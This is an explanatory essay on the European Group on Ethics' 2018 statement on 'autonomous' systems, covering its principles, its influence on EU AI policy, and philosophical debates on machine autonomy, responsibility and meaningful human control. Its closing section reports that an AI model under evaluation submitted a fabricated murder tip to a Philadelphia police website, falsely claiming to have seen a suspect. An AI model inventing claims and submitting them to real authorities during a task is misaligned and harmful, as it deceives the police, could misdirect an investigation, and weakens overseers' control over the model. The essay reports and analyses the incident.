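# The European Group on Ethics' 2018 statement on "autonomous" systems: moral responsibility and meaningful human control

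## What was the 2018 statement, and who wrote it?

*Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) is a 20-page text on the ethics of machines that act without a human directing them. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) wrote it. The EGE is an independent body that advises the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. Its members adopted the text in Brussels on 9 March 2018. They held that only humans have autonomy in the moral sense, that nobody can pass moral responsibility to a machine, and that humans must therefore stay in control of such systems, from cars to weapons. They also called for a common ethical and legal framework and proposed nine principles to guide it.

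### The EGE and its mandate

In 1991 the Commission set up a group of advisers on the ethics of biotechnology, and in 1997 it replaced them with the EGE and widened the remit to all of science and technology, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021). The rules that applied in 2018 date from May 2016. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2016/827* (2016) set them out, and a decision with the same terms replaced it within a week. Under those terms, the Commission's president appoints up to 15 members, who serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. Their independence is limited administratively because the Commission's research department runs the secretariat and the Commission has to agree the work programme.

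Under the 2016 rules, the EGE gives two kinds of advice. An Opinion surveys the state of the science, analyses the ethical issues thoroughly, makes recommendations and records any dissent by name. A Statement is a short text for when the Commission needs advice sooner, and a fuller Opinion can follow if necessary. The 2018 text is a Statement, which helps to explain why it settles in a sentence or two some matters that philosophers have debated at length. Neither form is binding. According to the imprint, the contents are "the collective opinion of the EGE" and should not be taken as an official position of the Commission.

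Fifteen members signed the statement, with no recorded dissent. The medical ethicist Christiane Woopen chaired the group. Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft, was the only rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting, as TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) confirms. He also co-wrote a philosophical theory of meaningful human control that year. The European Commission had appointed the fifteen a year earlier. Its *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017) describes a group ranging from biomedical scientists to scholars of information technology, philosophy of science and human rights law.

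### What prompted the statement

Machine learning was the immediate cause. A system built with it derives its rules from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. The EGE thought it "unfortunate" that some of the most powerful tools of this kind were also the most opaque, citing AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go. It thought nobody could understand exactly how AlphaGo had won. Such systems are opaque, it said, because people cannot trace how they reach their results beyond the initial algorithms, and because the data that shaped them may no longer be available for inspection.

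The EGE overstated parts of this. It wrote that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, started without knowing the rules of chess and reached world-champion level in four hours, but DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules and withheld only the record of human games. The EGE also wrote "impossible" on one page and "extremely hard - if not impossible" on the next. The softer wording is safer, and it is enough to support the argument that follows, since people who can barely follow what a system is doing will struggle to control it or answer for it.

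The EGE also pointed to a 2016 crash, the first in which a person died while driving in "autonomous" mode. It was troubled by the debate that followed, much of which focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Applied to cars, the question becomes whom the software should hit when a crash is unavoidable. The EGE objected that this framing "invites a calculating approach" and leaves out which design decisions led to the predicament, which values informed them, and who weighed those values when they conflicted.

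By the time of the statement, engineers' associations, companies and research institutes had begun to publish ethical codes for AI. The engineering body IEEE had a policy paper on ethical design, hundreds of people had signed the Future of Life Institute's 23 Asilomar principles, and the University of Montreal had put a draft declaration online for comment. The EGE called the result "a patchwork of disparate initiatives". It feared that developers would move their work to regions with lower standards, which it called "ethics shopping", and that a few industries or disciplines would dominate the discussion. Some countries had already legislated for self-driving cars while others had done nothing. This unevenness had led the European Parliament to call for European rules on robotics in a 2017 resolution, which is now better known for suggesting the idea of "electronic persons".

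### The argument in the order of the text

The background pages describe what the technology could do and who was paying for it. The EGE noted that advanced capabilities were becoming concentrated in largely private and proprietary ownership, and that states and large companies were pushing for more automation. It also introduced the sense of "autonomous" used in the statement's title. Engineers call a system "autonomous" when it can carry out tasks without human direction or control at the time, which is known as operational autonomy. Bots that trade shares in milliseconds and cars that brake by themselves both have it. The EGE kept the word in quotation marks throughout because it reserved autonomy in the proper sense for persons.

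The EGE then groups its key questions under safety, moral responsibility, governance, democratic decision-making and transparency. On responsibility, it asks who is responsible, "and in what sense", when a system with many human and artificial parts does harm. It also asks whether humans and smart machines can share control or responsibility, or whether people will serve as "moral crumple zones", placed in the system only to absorb the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

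One danger behind these questions is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, though the EGE did not use the term. This occurs when a system causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Suppose a delivery robot that has learned its behaviour from data knocks down a pedestrian. The engineers could not have foreseen the manoeuvre, the owner could not have stopped it, and the inspector who approved the robot followed every rule. If all three have a good excuse, the injured person has nobody to blame. A crumple zone is the reverse injustice, in which someone is blamed for something they did not control.

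The EGE set out its main philosophical argument in the section headed "key considerations". It defined autonomy as the capacity of human persons "to legislate for themselves", to choose their own norms, goals and purposes and to live by them. The EGE held that autonomy in this moral sense typically involves self-awareness and acting on reasons and values. It held that no artefact has this capacity, "however advanced and sophisticated", and concluded that no artefact can have the moral standing of a human person. A being has moral standing when others must respect its interests or dignity for its own sake.

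The EGE also argued that because humans have dignity, they must be able to intervene and take part in matters that concern them, and that managing people as one manages objects or data would be wrong even where it is technically feasible. It understood moral responsibility broadly, as causing something, having to give an account of it, having to compensate for the damage, deserving praise or blame, and carrying the duties of a social role. It held that no one can shift responsibility in any of these senses to "autonomous" technology.

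The statement's practical conclusion is that systems should be under meaningful human control, which means that humans keep enough control over a system to be morally responsible for what it does. The EGE credited the phrase to Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons. It was first used for lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The EGE wrote that there seemed to be "a broad consensus", for cars as well as weapons, that responsibility depends on such control. It said humans "should ultimately remain in control, and thus be morally responsible". It left open how much control is enough and what form it should take, questions to which it said "attention needs to turn".

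Before setting out its principles, the EGE asked the Commission to launch a wide public deliberation leading to an internationally recognised ethical and legal framework for designing, building, using and governing these systems. It wanted the EU to lead that process. It also asked the Commission to find out which existing laws could deal with the problems and whether new ones were needed.

### The nine principles

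The EGE drew its principles from the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They are (a) human dignity; (b) autonomy; (c) responsibility; (d) justice, equity and solidarity; (e) democracy; (f) rule of law and accountability; (g) security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity; (h) data protection and privacy; and (i) sustainability. The statement discusses control and responsibility mainly under three of these principles, and the headings don't reliably show which ones.

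The EGE places control under the principle of autonomy, saying that human freedom "translates into human responsibility and thus control over and knowledge about" these systems. It says people must be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to them. It adds that the systems have to be transparent and predictable, since users could not otherwise intervene or switch one off when they thought morality required it. On a strict reading, this would exclude much of the deep learning that the EGE had called unintelligible ten pages earlier, and nothing in the text indicates whether the EGE intended that.

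The principle of responsibility concerns conduct in research and development, not who answers for harm. Under it, developers should build systems that serve "the global social and environmental good", as determined by democratic deliberation, and take precautions against misuse and unacceptable risk.

Under the principle of rule of law and accountability, the EGE asked for "a fair and clear allocation of responsibilities" and urged governments and international organisations to clarify who is liable when a system's undesired behaviour causes damage. It did not propose how to divide that liability among makers, owners and users. None of the nine principles contains the phrase "meaningful human control", so anyone who adopted the list without the pages before it would find the demand for control expressed only in terms of human autonomy.

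### Into the Commission's guidelines

In a press release titled *Artificial intelligence*, issued the day the statement appeared, the European Commission (2018) invited applications for an expert group that would draft guidelines on AI ethics, "building on today's statement". Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, said that the statement "lays the groundwork for our reply" to the question of what society Europeans want to live in. The Commission also sought members that day for a second group, on liability and new technologies.

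The outcome was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from companies, universities and civil society. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator at the Commission, reports that the statement was the group's first theoretical input and that an EGE representative presented it at the opening meeting in June 2018. But the expert group also had to tell developers how to protect human autonomy in practice, which a list of principles does not do.

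The AI4People project, led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also produced a digest of AI principles in the time between the two texts. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six sets of principles, including the EGE's, and condensed their 47 principles into five: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics. Explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works, and it draws partly on the EGE's "accountability". Floridi and colleagues quoted the EGE directly on autonomy and concluded that humans should keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate and to take them back. They found that only the EGE's list defended solidarity in institutions such as social insurance and healthcare.

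The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The group acknowledged the EGE's nine principles and adopted AI4People's five, but it still kept the EGE's central concern. It called it "paramount" that AI should not undermine the necessity for human responsibility, and wrote of lethal autonomous weapons that human beings "are, and must remain, responsible and accountable for all casualties".

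A footnote in the draft defines operational autonomy more technically, as level four on a five-level scale, where a system can set its own actions or plans for goals it has received. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence assigned responsibility to the developer at levels one and two. It named nobody for the higher levels, where a responsibility gap is most likely to open.

The draft also departs from the EGE on whether machines could ever have moral autonomy. The EGE had ruled this out for any artefact. The expert group wrote only that current systems could not form their own moral judgements and act on them, and warned that developing systems that could might make it harder to keep humans responsible. Smuha reports that both the group's members and those who commented on the draft were divided over whether to mention artificial moral agents at all.

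The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments. They rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group derived seven requirements from these principles, and two of them continue the EGE's theme of responsibility and human control. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises accountability as covering audits and redress for people harmed by a system. Human agency and oversight can mean that a person is able to intervene in every decision, monitors the system as it runs, or decides when and whether to use it.

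*Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission's formal response, confirmed that the guidelines "build in particular on" the work of the EGE and of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The Commission also endorsed a more flexible view of control than the EGE's, writing that the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. On that view, a developer can partly make up for weak oversight by other means, whereas the EGE had held that no one can be responsible without human control. The guidelines were voluntary and created no new legal obligations, so the EGE's request for a legal framework was still unanswered in April 2019.

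## Why is "autonomous" in quotation marks, and does the argument hold?

The quotation marks stand for an argument, which the EGE made in two paragraphs without citing any philosopher. In numbered form, it runs:

1. Autonomy is the capacity of human persons to legislate for themselves.
2. The mental processes behind this capacity typically involve self-awareness, self-consciousness and "self-authorship according to reasons and values".
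3. Only human beings therefore have autonomy in the ethical sense, and it is "somewhat of a misnomer" to apply the word to artefacts.
4. No artefact, however advanced, can therefore have the moral standing of a human person or inherit human dignity.
5. Human dignity is the foundation of human rights, and it requires that people can intervene in matters that concern them.

The EGE conceded that the technical usage of "autonomous" had "widely gained currency" among scientists and the public. It asked only that people remember that the original sense "ought not to be relativised". The quotation marks are hard to use consistently, and the EGE itself once wrote "Autonomous Vehicles" without marks around the adjective. Its rapporteur also left them off in his own philosophical paper that year.

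### Self-legislation

The idea of autonomy as self-legislation comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he asked where moral rules get their authority. Someone who keeps a promise only for fear of punishment takes the rule from outside, while someone who keeps it because promise-breaking could never be a rule for everyone takes it from their own reason. Kant called the second kind of will autonomous, from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and he made autonomy the basis of dignity. For Kant, things have a price and can be replaced with an equivalent, but a being that gives itself the moral law has a worth that nothing can replace.

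The EGE kept Kant's link between autonomy and dignity but changed his idea of autonomy in two ways. Its definition includes a right to set one's own standards and choose one's own goals in life. This is closer to the modern notion of running one's own life than to Kant's view, in which reason limits the standards a person may adopt. Kant also attributed autonomy to all rational beings, including any from another planet. The EGE wrote "human persons" into the definition, so its conclusion about humans is partly built into that definition.

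### One word, two meanings

People who call a robot autonomous usually mean only that it can operate without constant supervision. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that moves around the house by itself. This operational autonomy differs from moral autonomy, which Misselhorn describes in Kant's terms as setting oneself ends. To be morally autonomous, the vacuum cleaner would have to decide for itself whether cleaning was a goal worth pursuing.

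Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, give a reason to keep these meanings apart. An engineer who calls a robot autonomous is describing what it does, while a doctor who respects a patient's autonomy is following a rule about how to treat people. Someone who uses the human word for a machine may go from describing the machine to applying that rule to it without noticing.

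Funk and Coeckelbergh suggest sorting tools by how much of the energy, movement and control comes from the machine and how much from the human body. A hand axe is at one end, since its user supplies all three. A social robot is much further along if it registers how often its user forgets the door key and starts memory games to help. A totally autonomous machine is at the far end, and "tool" might no longer be the right word for it. They call such a machine science fiction but "not totally inconceivable", so they support the EGE's distinction but not its claim that no machine could ever be autonomous.

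Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines* replies to the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who distinguish moral from engineering autonomy much as the EGE does. Tollon doubts that the word "autonomous" is helpful in either sense. The objection to the engineering sense is that developers prepare a system, run it, find a fault and take it back for repair, so its intelligence is a joint product of people and machine. Tollon concludes that nobody should speak of autonomy in the design of such systems, "at least for now", though the word may suit descriptions of how they behave. This does little to undermine operational autonomy, which concerns only what happens while a system is running, so a car that people repair between trips can still have it.

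Tollon objects that the moral sense of autonomy brings in the dispute over free will. Johnson grounds human autonomy in a freedom that prior causes do not determine, and many philosophers doubt that anyone has it. The EGE largely avoids this problem because it appealed to self-awareness and reasons, which people may have whether or not their choices have prior causes. One of Tollon's examples even supports the EGE. A drone flies itself to a location that a human entered before take-off, and the strike kills civilians because the human made a mistake. The drone was operationally autonomous throughout, but nobody would blame it.

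### Could a machine ever qualify?

"Autonomous" can have two meanings, and a machine might one day satisfy both. To rule this out, the EGE needed a reason to think that no artefact could be self-aware or act on its own reasons, but it gave none. It inferred from what the relevant mental processes "typically entail" that autonomy "can therefore only be attributed to human beings". But typical features need not be necessary, and something other than a human might have even the necessary ones. The phrase "however advanced and sophisticated" extends an observation about the machines of 2018 to all future machines.

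The claim that no existing machine qualifies is easier to defend. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue this for the AI systems of their time. The theories of personal autonomy they draw on require an autonomous agent's values to be its own and not the product of manipulation or oppression. The agent must also be able to reflect critically on those values, revise them, and regard itself as entitled to set its own ends. A language model can produce the words "I respect myself", but they hold that it cannot develop self-respect because it does not understand or value itself. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, since the systems get their values from others through training and cannot step back and revise them.

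Formosa and colleagues described language models as fundamentally reactive and unable to adapt to new contexts. That description fits the chatbots they had in mind better than the agents of 2026, which work through long tasks and change course when an attempt fails. Their point about values holds up better, because an agent may be very good at finding ways to reach a goal and still be unable to ask whether the goal is worth reaching.

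Formosa and colleagues also suggest that a future machine without consciousness might count as a moral agent in a limited sense, if it could identify what matters morally in a situation, weigh competing principles and decide well across a wide range of new cases. In their example, a toaster with a warning light reflects its designer's concern for safety. An imaginary toaster that switched on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people would be doing some moral reasoning, but in far too narrow a field to be a moral agent. They admit that an advanced system might only appear to deliberate, and that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will reject their suggestion.

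Misselhorn treats agency as a matter of degree. A chess program is a simple agent because it pursues a goal intelligently and makes moves that its programmers could neither predict nor match. Some systems could also be moral agents in a functional sense if they process the morally relevant facts of a situation and apply a suitable norm. They would still lack consciousness, intentionality and the capacity for critical reflection, which Misselhorn doubts machines will ever have. Their status as moral agents would also depend on people. Misselhorn argues that a chatbot that offers help to users in a mental crisis would stop being a moral agent if it kept running after humanity died out, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen, whereas the last surviving human would still be one.

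In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung measures agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Autonomy here means starting one's own behaviour and relying more on what one has learned than on what a designer built in. A cat scores high on autonomy, while ChatGPT, as Dung knew it, lacked even the minimal form because it did nothing until someone typed a prompt. Many of the agents of 2026 need far less prompting.

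The EGE's concept of autonomy is closest to what Dung calls intentionality, which at its highest level is the ability to reflect on one's own reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung defines this ability without mentioning consciousness and leaves open whether a being could have it without being conscious. The EGE's argument treats self-awareness and acting on reasons as a single set of abilities that humans have and artefacts lack. If Dung is right that these abilities can exist separately, a machine could acquire some of them without the others, and classifying it as simply autonomous or not would describe it badly.

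### What standing could a machine have?

The EGE denied that artefacts could have "the moral standing of the human person", which leaves open whether they could have some other moral standing, as many people believe animals do. Formosa and colleagues use the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is not a moral agent, so nobody can sensibly blame it, but it would be wrong to torture it for fun. If a machine could suffer, it might have the same kind of standing without being autonomous in the EGE's sense. Formosa and colleagues think such standing requires consciousness, because a being has to register whether its interests are going well or badly. Nobody would therefore owe anything to their hypothetical machine that reasons morally without being conscious, even though it would be an agent with duties to others.

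Autonomy is a doubtful test even for full human standing. A newborn baby cannot legislate for itself, yet it has human dignity. The EGE seems to agree, because its first principle defines dignity as "the inherent human state of being worthy of respect" and does not mention autonomy. But if dignity comes with being human, a machine lacks it because it is not human, and the argument about autonomy is unnecessary. If dignity comes from autonomy, the EGE has to explain why a baby has dignity and accept that an autonomous machine would have it too. The statement does not make clear which view the EGE holds.

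In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) defends autonomy as one source of moral standing, alongside the capacity for a life that goes well or badly. Mogensen imagines Artemis, an agent who might be an alien or a robot. She guides her behaviour by rational reflection, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing, understands her options, and did not get her values through manipulation. But she has no feelings of any kind. On most theories of well-being, this means nothing can be good or bad for her, so nobody can benefit or harm her. Mogensen argues that people could still wrong her.

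One argument is that respect for people's decisions is separate from concern for their welfare. If someone secretly adds meat to a vegan housemate's stew because the housemate needs the protein, this is wrong because it overrides her decision, not because it damages her health. Mogensen sees no reason to deny an agent respect for its decisions because it lacks welfare. The other argument adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose someone could give a hamster a huckleberry by killing any number of agents like Artemis. Mogensen expects that most people would find this monstrous, and the agents' autonomy would explain why.

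The huckleberry case rests on an intuition about imaginary beings that not everyone will share. The stew case is stronger, but it involves a person who also has feelings, so it cannot show by itself that autonomy would be enough without them. Mogensen is more tentative about consciousness. On some theories, a being without consciousness could not have justified beliefs about the world, and so could not be rational enough to be autonomous. Mogensen grants that agents like Artemis may not exist yet but thinks they might soon.

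This is awkward for the EGE because Mogensen accepts the connection it drew between autonomy and standing. The EGE's argument then depends on its claim that machines cannot become autonomous, which it asserted without defending. Other philosophers reject the connection. Dung, who does not take a side, reports that the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, although a growing number of authors think some form of agency would be enough.

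### Dignity without the misnomer

The EGE's demand that people be able to intervene in decisions about them withstands these objections because it rests on human dignity and human rights, and so does not depend on what machines are. If a human official at a benefits office stops a family's payments, the family is entitled to reasons and an appeal, even though the official is as autonomous as anyone. That entitlement comes from the family's own standing, so the family would keep it if software replaced the official, even if the software turned out to be a person.

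The EGE added that humans should determine which values technology serves and which final goals are worth pursuing, and that this "cannot be left to machines, no matter how powerful they are". The same reasoning applies to most of this. People have a claim to decide how their own societies work. The question of whether humans should decide alone would arise only if some machines had interests of their own, and the EGE had set that possibility aside when it denied that machines could be autonomous.

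### Electronic persons

The European Parliament had directly raised the question of robots' legal status in its 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Members asked the Commission to consider several ways of dealing with the damage that robots cause, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last option was to make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" "in the long run", a specific legal status that would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. The EGE cited the committee report behind the resolution but never mentioned electronic persons.

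The statement argues that robots could not be persons in the moral sense, but the European Parliament had not claimed that they were. Its resolution describes a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature" and holds that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The proposal for legal personhood addressed a practical worry that the more independently a robot acts, the harder it may be to trace damage to a particular maker, owner or user, which could leave the victim without compensation. Legal personhood does not require a conscience or self-awareness. Companies, for example, are legal persons that own property and owe damages.

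So the misnomer argument does not refute electronic personhood. The EGE's separate claim that liability cannot pass to a machine does conflict with electronic personhood, and there are also practical objections, such as that a robot has only the money people set aside for it. The resolution does, however, illustrate the confusion that worried the EGE, because it uses "autonomy" in two senses that readers must tell apart from context. In the main text, autonomy is something robots acquire "through sensors and/or by exchanging data". In the annexed code for engineers, it is a person's capacity to make an informed and uncoerced decision about dealing with robots.

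### The word in the AI Act

The EU's legislators did not adopt the quotation marks. Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, in the preamble, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. Both passages use the word in an operational sense and do not mention self-awareness, values or dignity.

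The threshold is also very low. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat a system as lacking autonomy only if it depends entirely on manual human operation. A program that needs a person to type in the data still has enough autonomy, provided that nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Every AI system under the Act must have some autonomy in this sense, including the spam filter the Commission uses to illustrate machine learning. The EGE had understood the technical term to mean "the highest degree of automation", which few people would attribute to a spam filter.

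The EGE therefore lost the argument about usage, but the Act's definition does not contradict its view of persons. Because the legislators spelled out what they meant by autonomy, nobody can infer from the definition that an AI system has moral standing or deserves respect. A clear definition achieves much of what the EGE wanted from the quotation marks. The Commission also advises providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they design human oversight for it, which fits the EGE's concern with control.

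## Who is responsible for what such a system does?

The EGE held that nobody can shift moral responsibility, "in whatever sense", to a machine. This includes the five aspects of responsibility it listed: causality, accountability, liability, praise and blame, and the duties of a social role.

This is too strong for causality. A delivery robot that knocks down a pedestrian causes the fall, as a falling branch might. The EGE wrote that such systems "may accomplish things which are not foreseen" by their designers or owners. It may have meant only human causes, since it introduced the five as aspects of "human agency", but then the claim is true by definition, whatever robots do.

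Legislators decide who can be held liable, and they could extend liability to robots as they have to companies. The claim that robots "cannot" be liable can therefore only mean that they should not be.

The claim is strongest for the other three aspects. A robot can record what it did, and a language model can produce an explanation, but the duty to explain belongs to whoever deployed the system. A hospital can have software check a dose, but the pharmacist or the hospital remains responsible to the patient. There is little point in blaming a system that cannot understand why people are angry.

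### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Even if the EGE is right that a machine is not responsible, that does not mean some human is. If lightning burns down a barn, neither the lightning nor anyone else is responsible. Harm done by a learning system could leave a similar responsibility gap if the engineers, the owner and the inspector all have good excuses, and a ban on blaming machines would not close it.

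Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, separates two worries that people often confuse. The first is that nobody is responsible for a harm. The second is that somebody is, but nobody can find out who, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the software or because its workings are opaque. Some philosophers deny that machines create the first problem. Veluwenkamp thinks control would matter even if they were right, because the person who ought to answer for the system should be the one who controls it.

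The EGE used the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse injustice, in which the person nearest the technology takes the blame, protecting the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the person inside rather than the machine.

Such cases can be hard to judge. Later in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. There was some basis for blaming the driver, who could have braked, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that rarely required intervention.

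### A theory of control: tracking and tracing

Nine days before the statement appeared, its rapporteur co-published a theory of the control that responsibility requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for human action. On this view, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions. It must enable the person to recognise good reasons and act on them in a wide enough range of circumstances, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees that someone outside needs help but cannot leave the house fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose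 that method.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines by treating them as part of the process through which people act. Their version of the condition about reasons, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell huskies from wolves and sorted new photographs correctly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and the classifier relied on the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking therefore requires more than a good record, because the system must also get things right when circumstances change.

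Tracking does not have to be perfect, and the reasons need not be the user's. A self-driving car should obey the traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane may keep the car under control.

The ownership condition becomes "tracing". At least one human involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. They need not be in control at the moment of an accident. Drunk drivers may be unable to drive safely by the time they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Similarly, pilots should check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems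 will let them do what is right, and the designers should make that check feasible.

Because one person must have both kinds of understanding, there can be a gap in responsibility even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a system's limits but assume its users will be responsible for what it does, and users who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the system can do. Their case is military, but the same could happen with diagnostic software in a hospital. If a rule simply named the user as responsible, the victim would have someone to blame, but the user would have no more control over the system than before.

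### Does the theory fit the statement?

The theory fits awkwardly with the EGE's argument, which rests on a Kantian capacity to make laws for oneself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven associate Kant with the view that humans have a special power to escape ordinary causes. They work instead from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions are caused like any other event. They take no side in the wider debate about free will. Compatibilism suits them because it does not imply that humans lose responsibility whenever a machine makes a decision. They argue that greater autonomy in machines "can and should be combined with human control and responsibility".

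The EGE described "autonomous" systems as working "without human control" but also demanded that humans control them. This demand makes sense if meaningful control can come from good design and preparation, and not only from someone steering the system at the time.

But compatibilism also weakens the claim that no machine could be responsible. If responsibility requires responsiveness to reasons and ownership of one's decisions, a machine that had both would seem to qualify. Existing machines are poor candidates, particularly for ownership, which involves seeing oneself as a fair target of other people's reactions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify that the responsible agent must be human, but nothing in the theory they borrow shows that this must always be true.

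### Whose reasons should a system track?

Veluwenkamp finds the tracking condition ambiguous between two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Researchers who applied the theory to cars and smart homes mostly wanted systems to follow people's intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, as guidance control does. Drug addicts' cravings give them a motivating reason to take the drug, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons to stop.

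Part of the confusion comes from the original paper. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can satisfy tracking while it carries out the wrongful plan of the person who deploys it. That is plausible if tracking means following that person's motives, but much less so if it means responding to what the person ought to do.

Choosing normative reasons makes it harder to say who is responsible. A daughter may have a reason to visit her mother in hospital that a stranger does not share. But classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are shared, because everyone ought to bring about the most happiness. On their view, a car's driver and its designer have the same moral reasons, so showing that the car responds to those reasons cannot settle whether the driver or the designer is responsible.

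Defenders of the theory could reject utilitarianism or go back to tracking motives. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts. This repair is sensible, but it relies heavily on tracing, which requires at least one person with the right understanding and does not specify how to divide responsibility among several.

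### Four properties for designers

Engineers need something more concrete than tracking and tracing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system should have:

1. The system has explicit limits on where it can work and where it ought to. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. Designers would add moral limits, much as a hammer can be a weapon but should not be one.
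2. Humans and machines have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. It is dangerous if a driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge.
3. The people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. Records connect what the system does to human decisions. People know they are responsible when they make those decisions, and others can later work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

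The third property guards against moral crumple zones. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine an employer whose software scores job applicants' video interviews by their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. A manager makes the final decision but gets no explanation of the scores. If the manager simply approves the software's list, the manager has the authority to control the decision but not the ability. The employer should give the manager the information and time to judge the applicants properly, or stop treating the signature as control.

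The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, acknowledge. It addresses the worry that someone is responsible but nobody can find out who. The properties came from structured brainstorming at Delft, and the car and hiring cases are scenarios, not trials. The properties are easier to apply to a system with one job than to the general-purpose agents of 2026, which can act on almost any website.

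### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on random web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In the message, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from Anthropic's report, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site gave no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

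The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates this to 7 October. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described this and other incidents.

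In this case, the five aspects of responsibility do not all fall on the same party. The model caused the false tip, and so did the people who gave it live internet access and loose instructions. Anthropic gave the account by notifying the agencies involved and briefing the White House. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that its representatives also met police officials. There was little damage to compensate, since nobody acted on the tip. The police directed their criticism at people, calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Bot Mutiny reports, and saying that technology companies must prevent such submissions. As for the duties of its role, Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it cut off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

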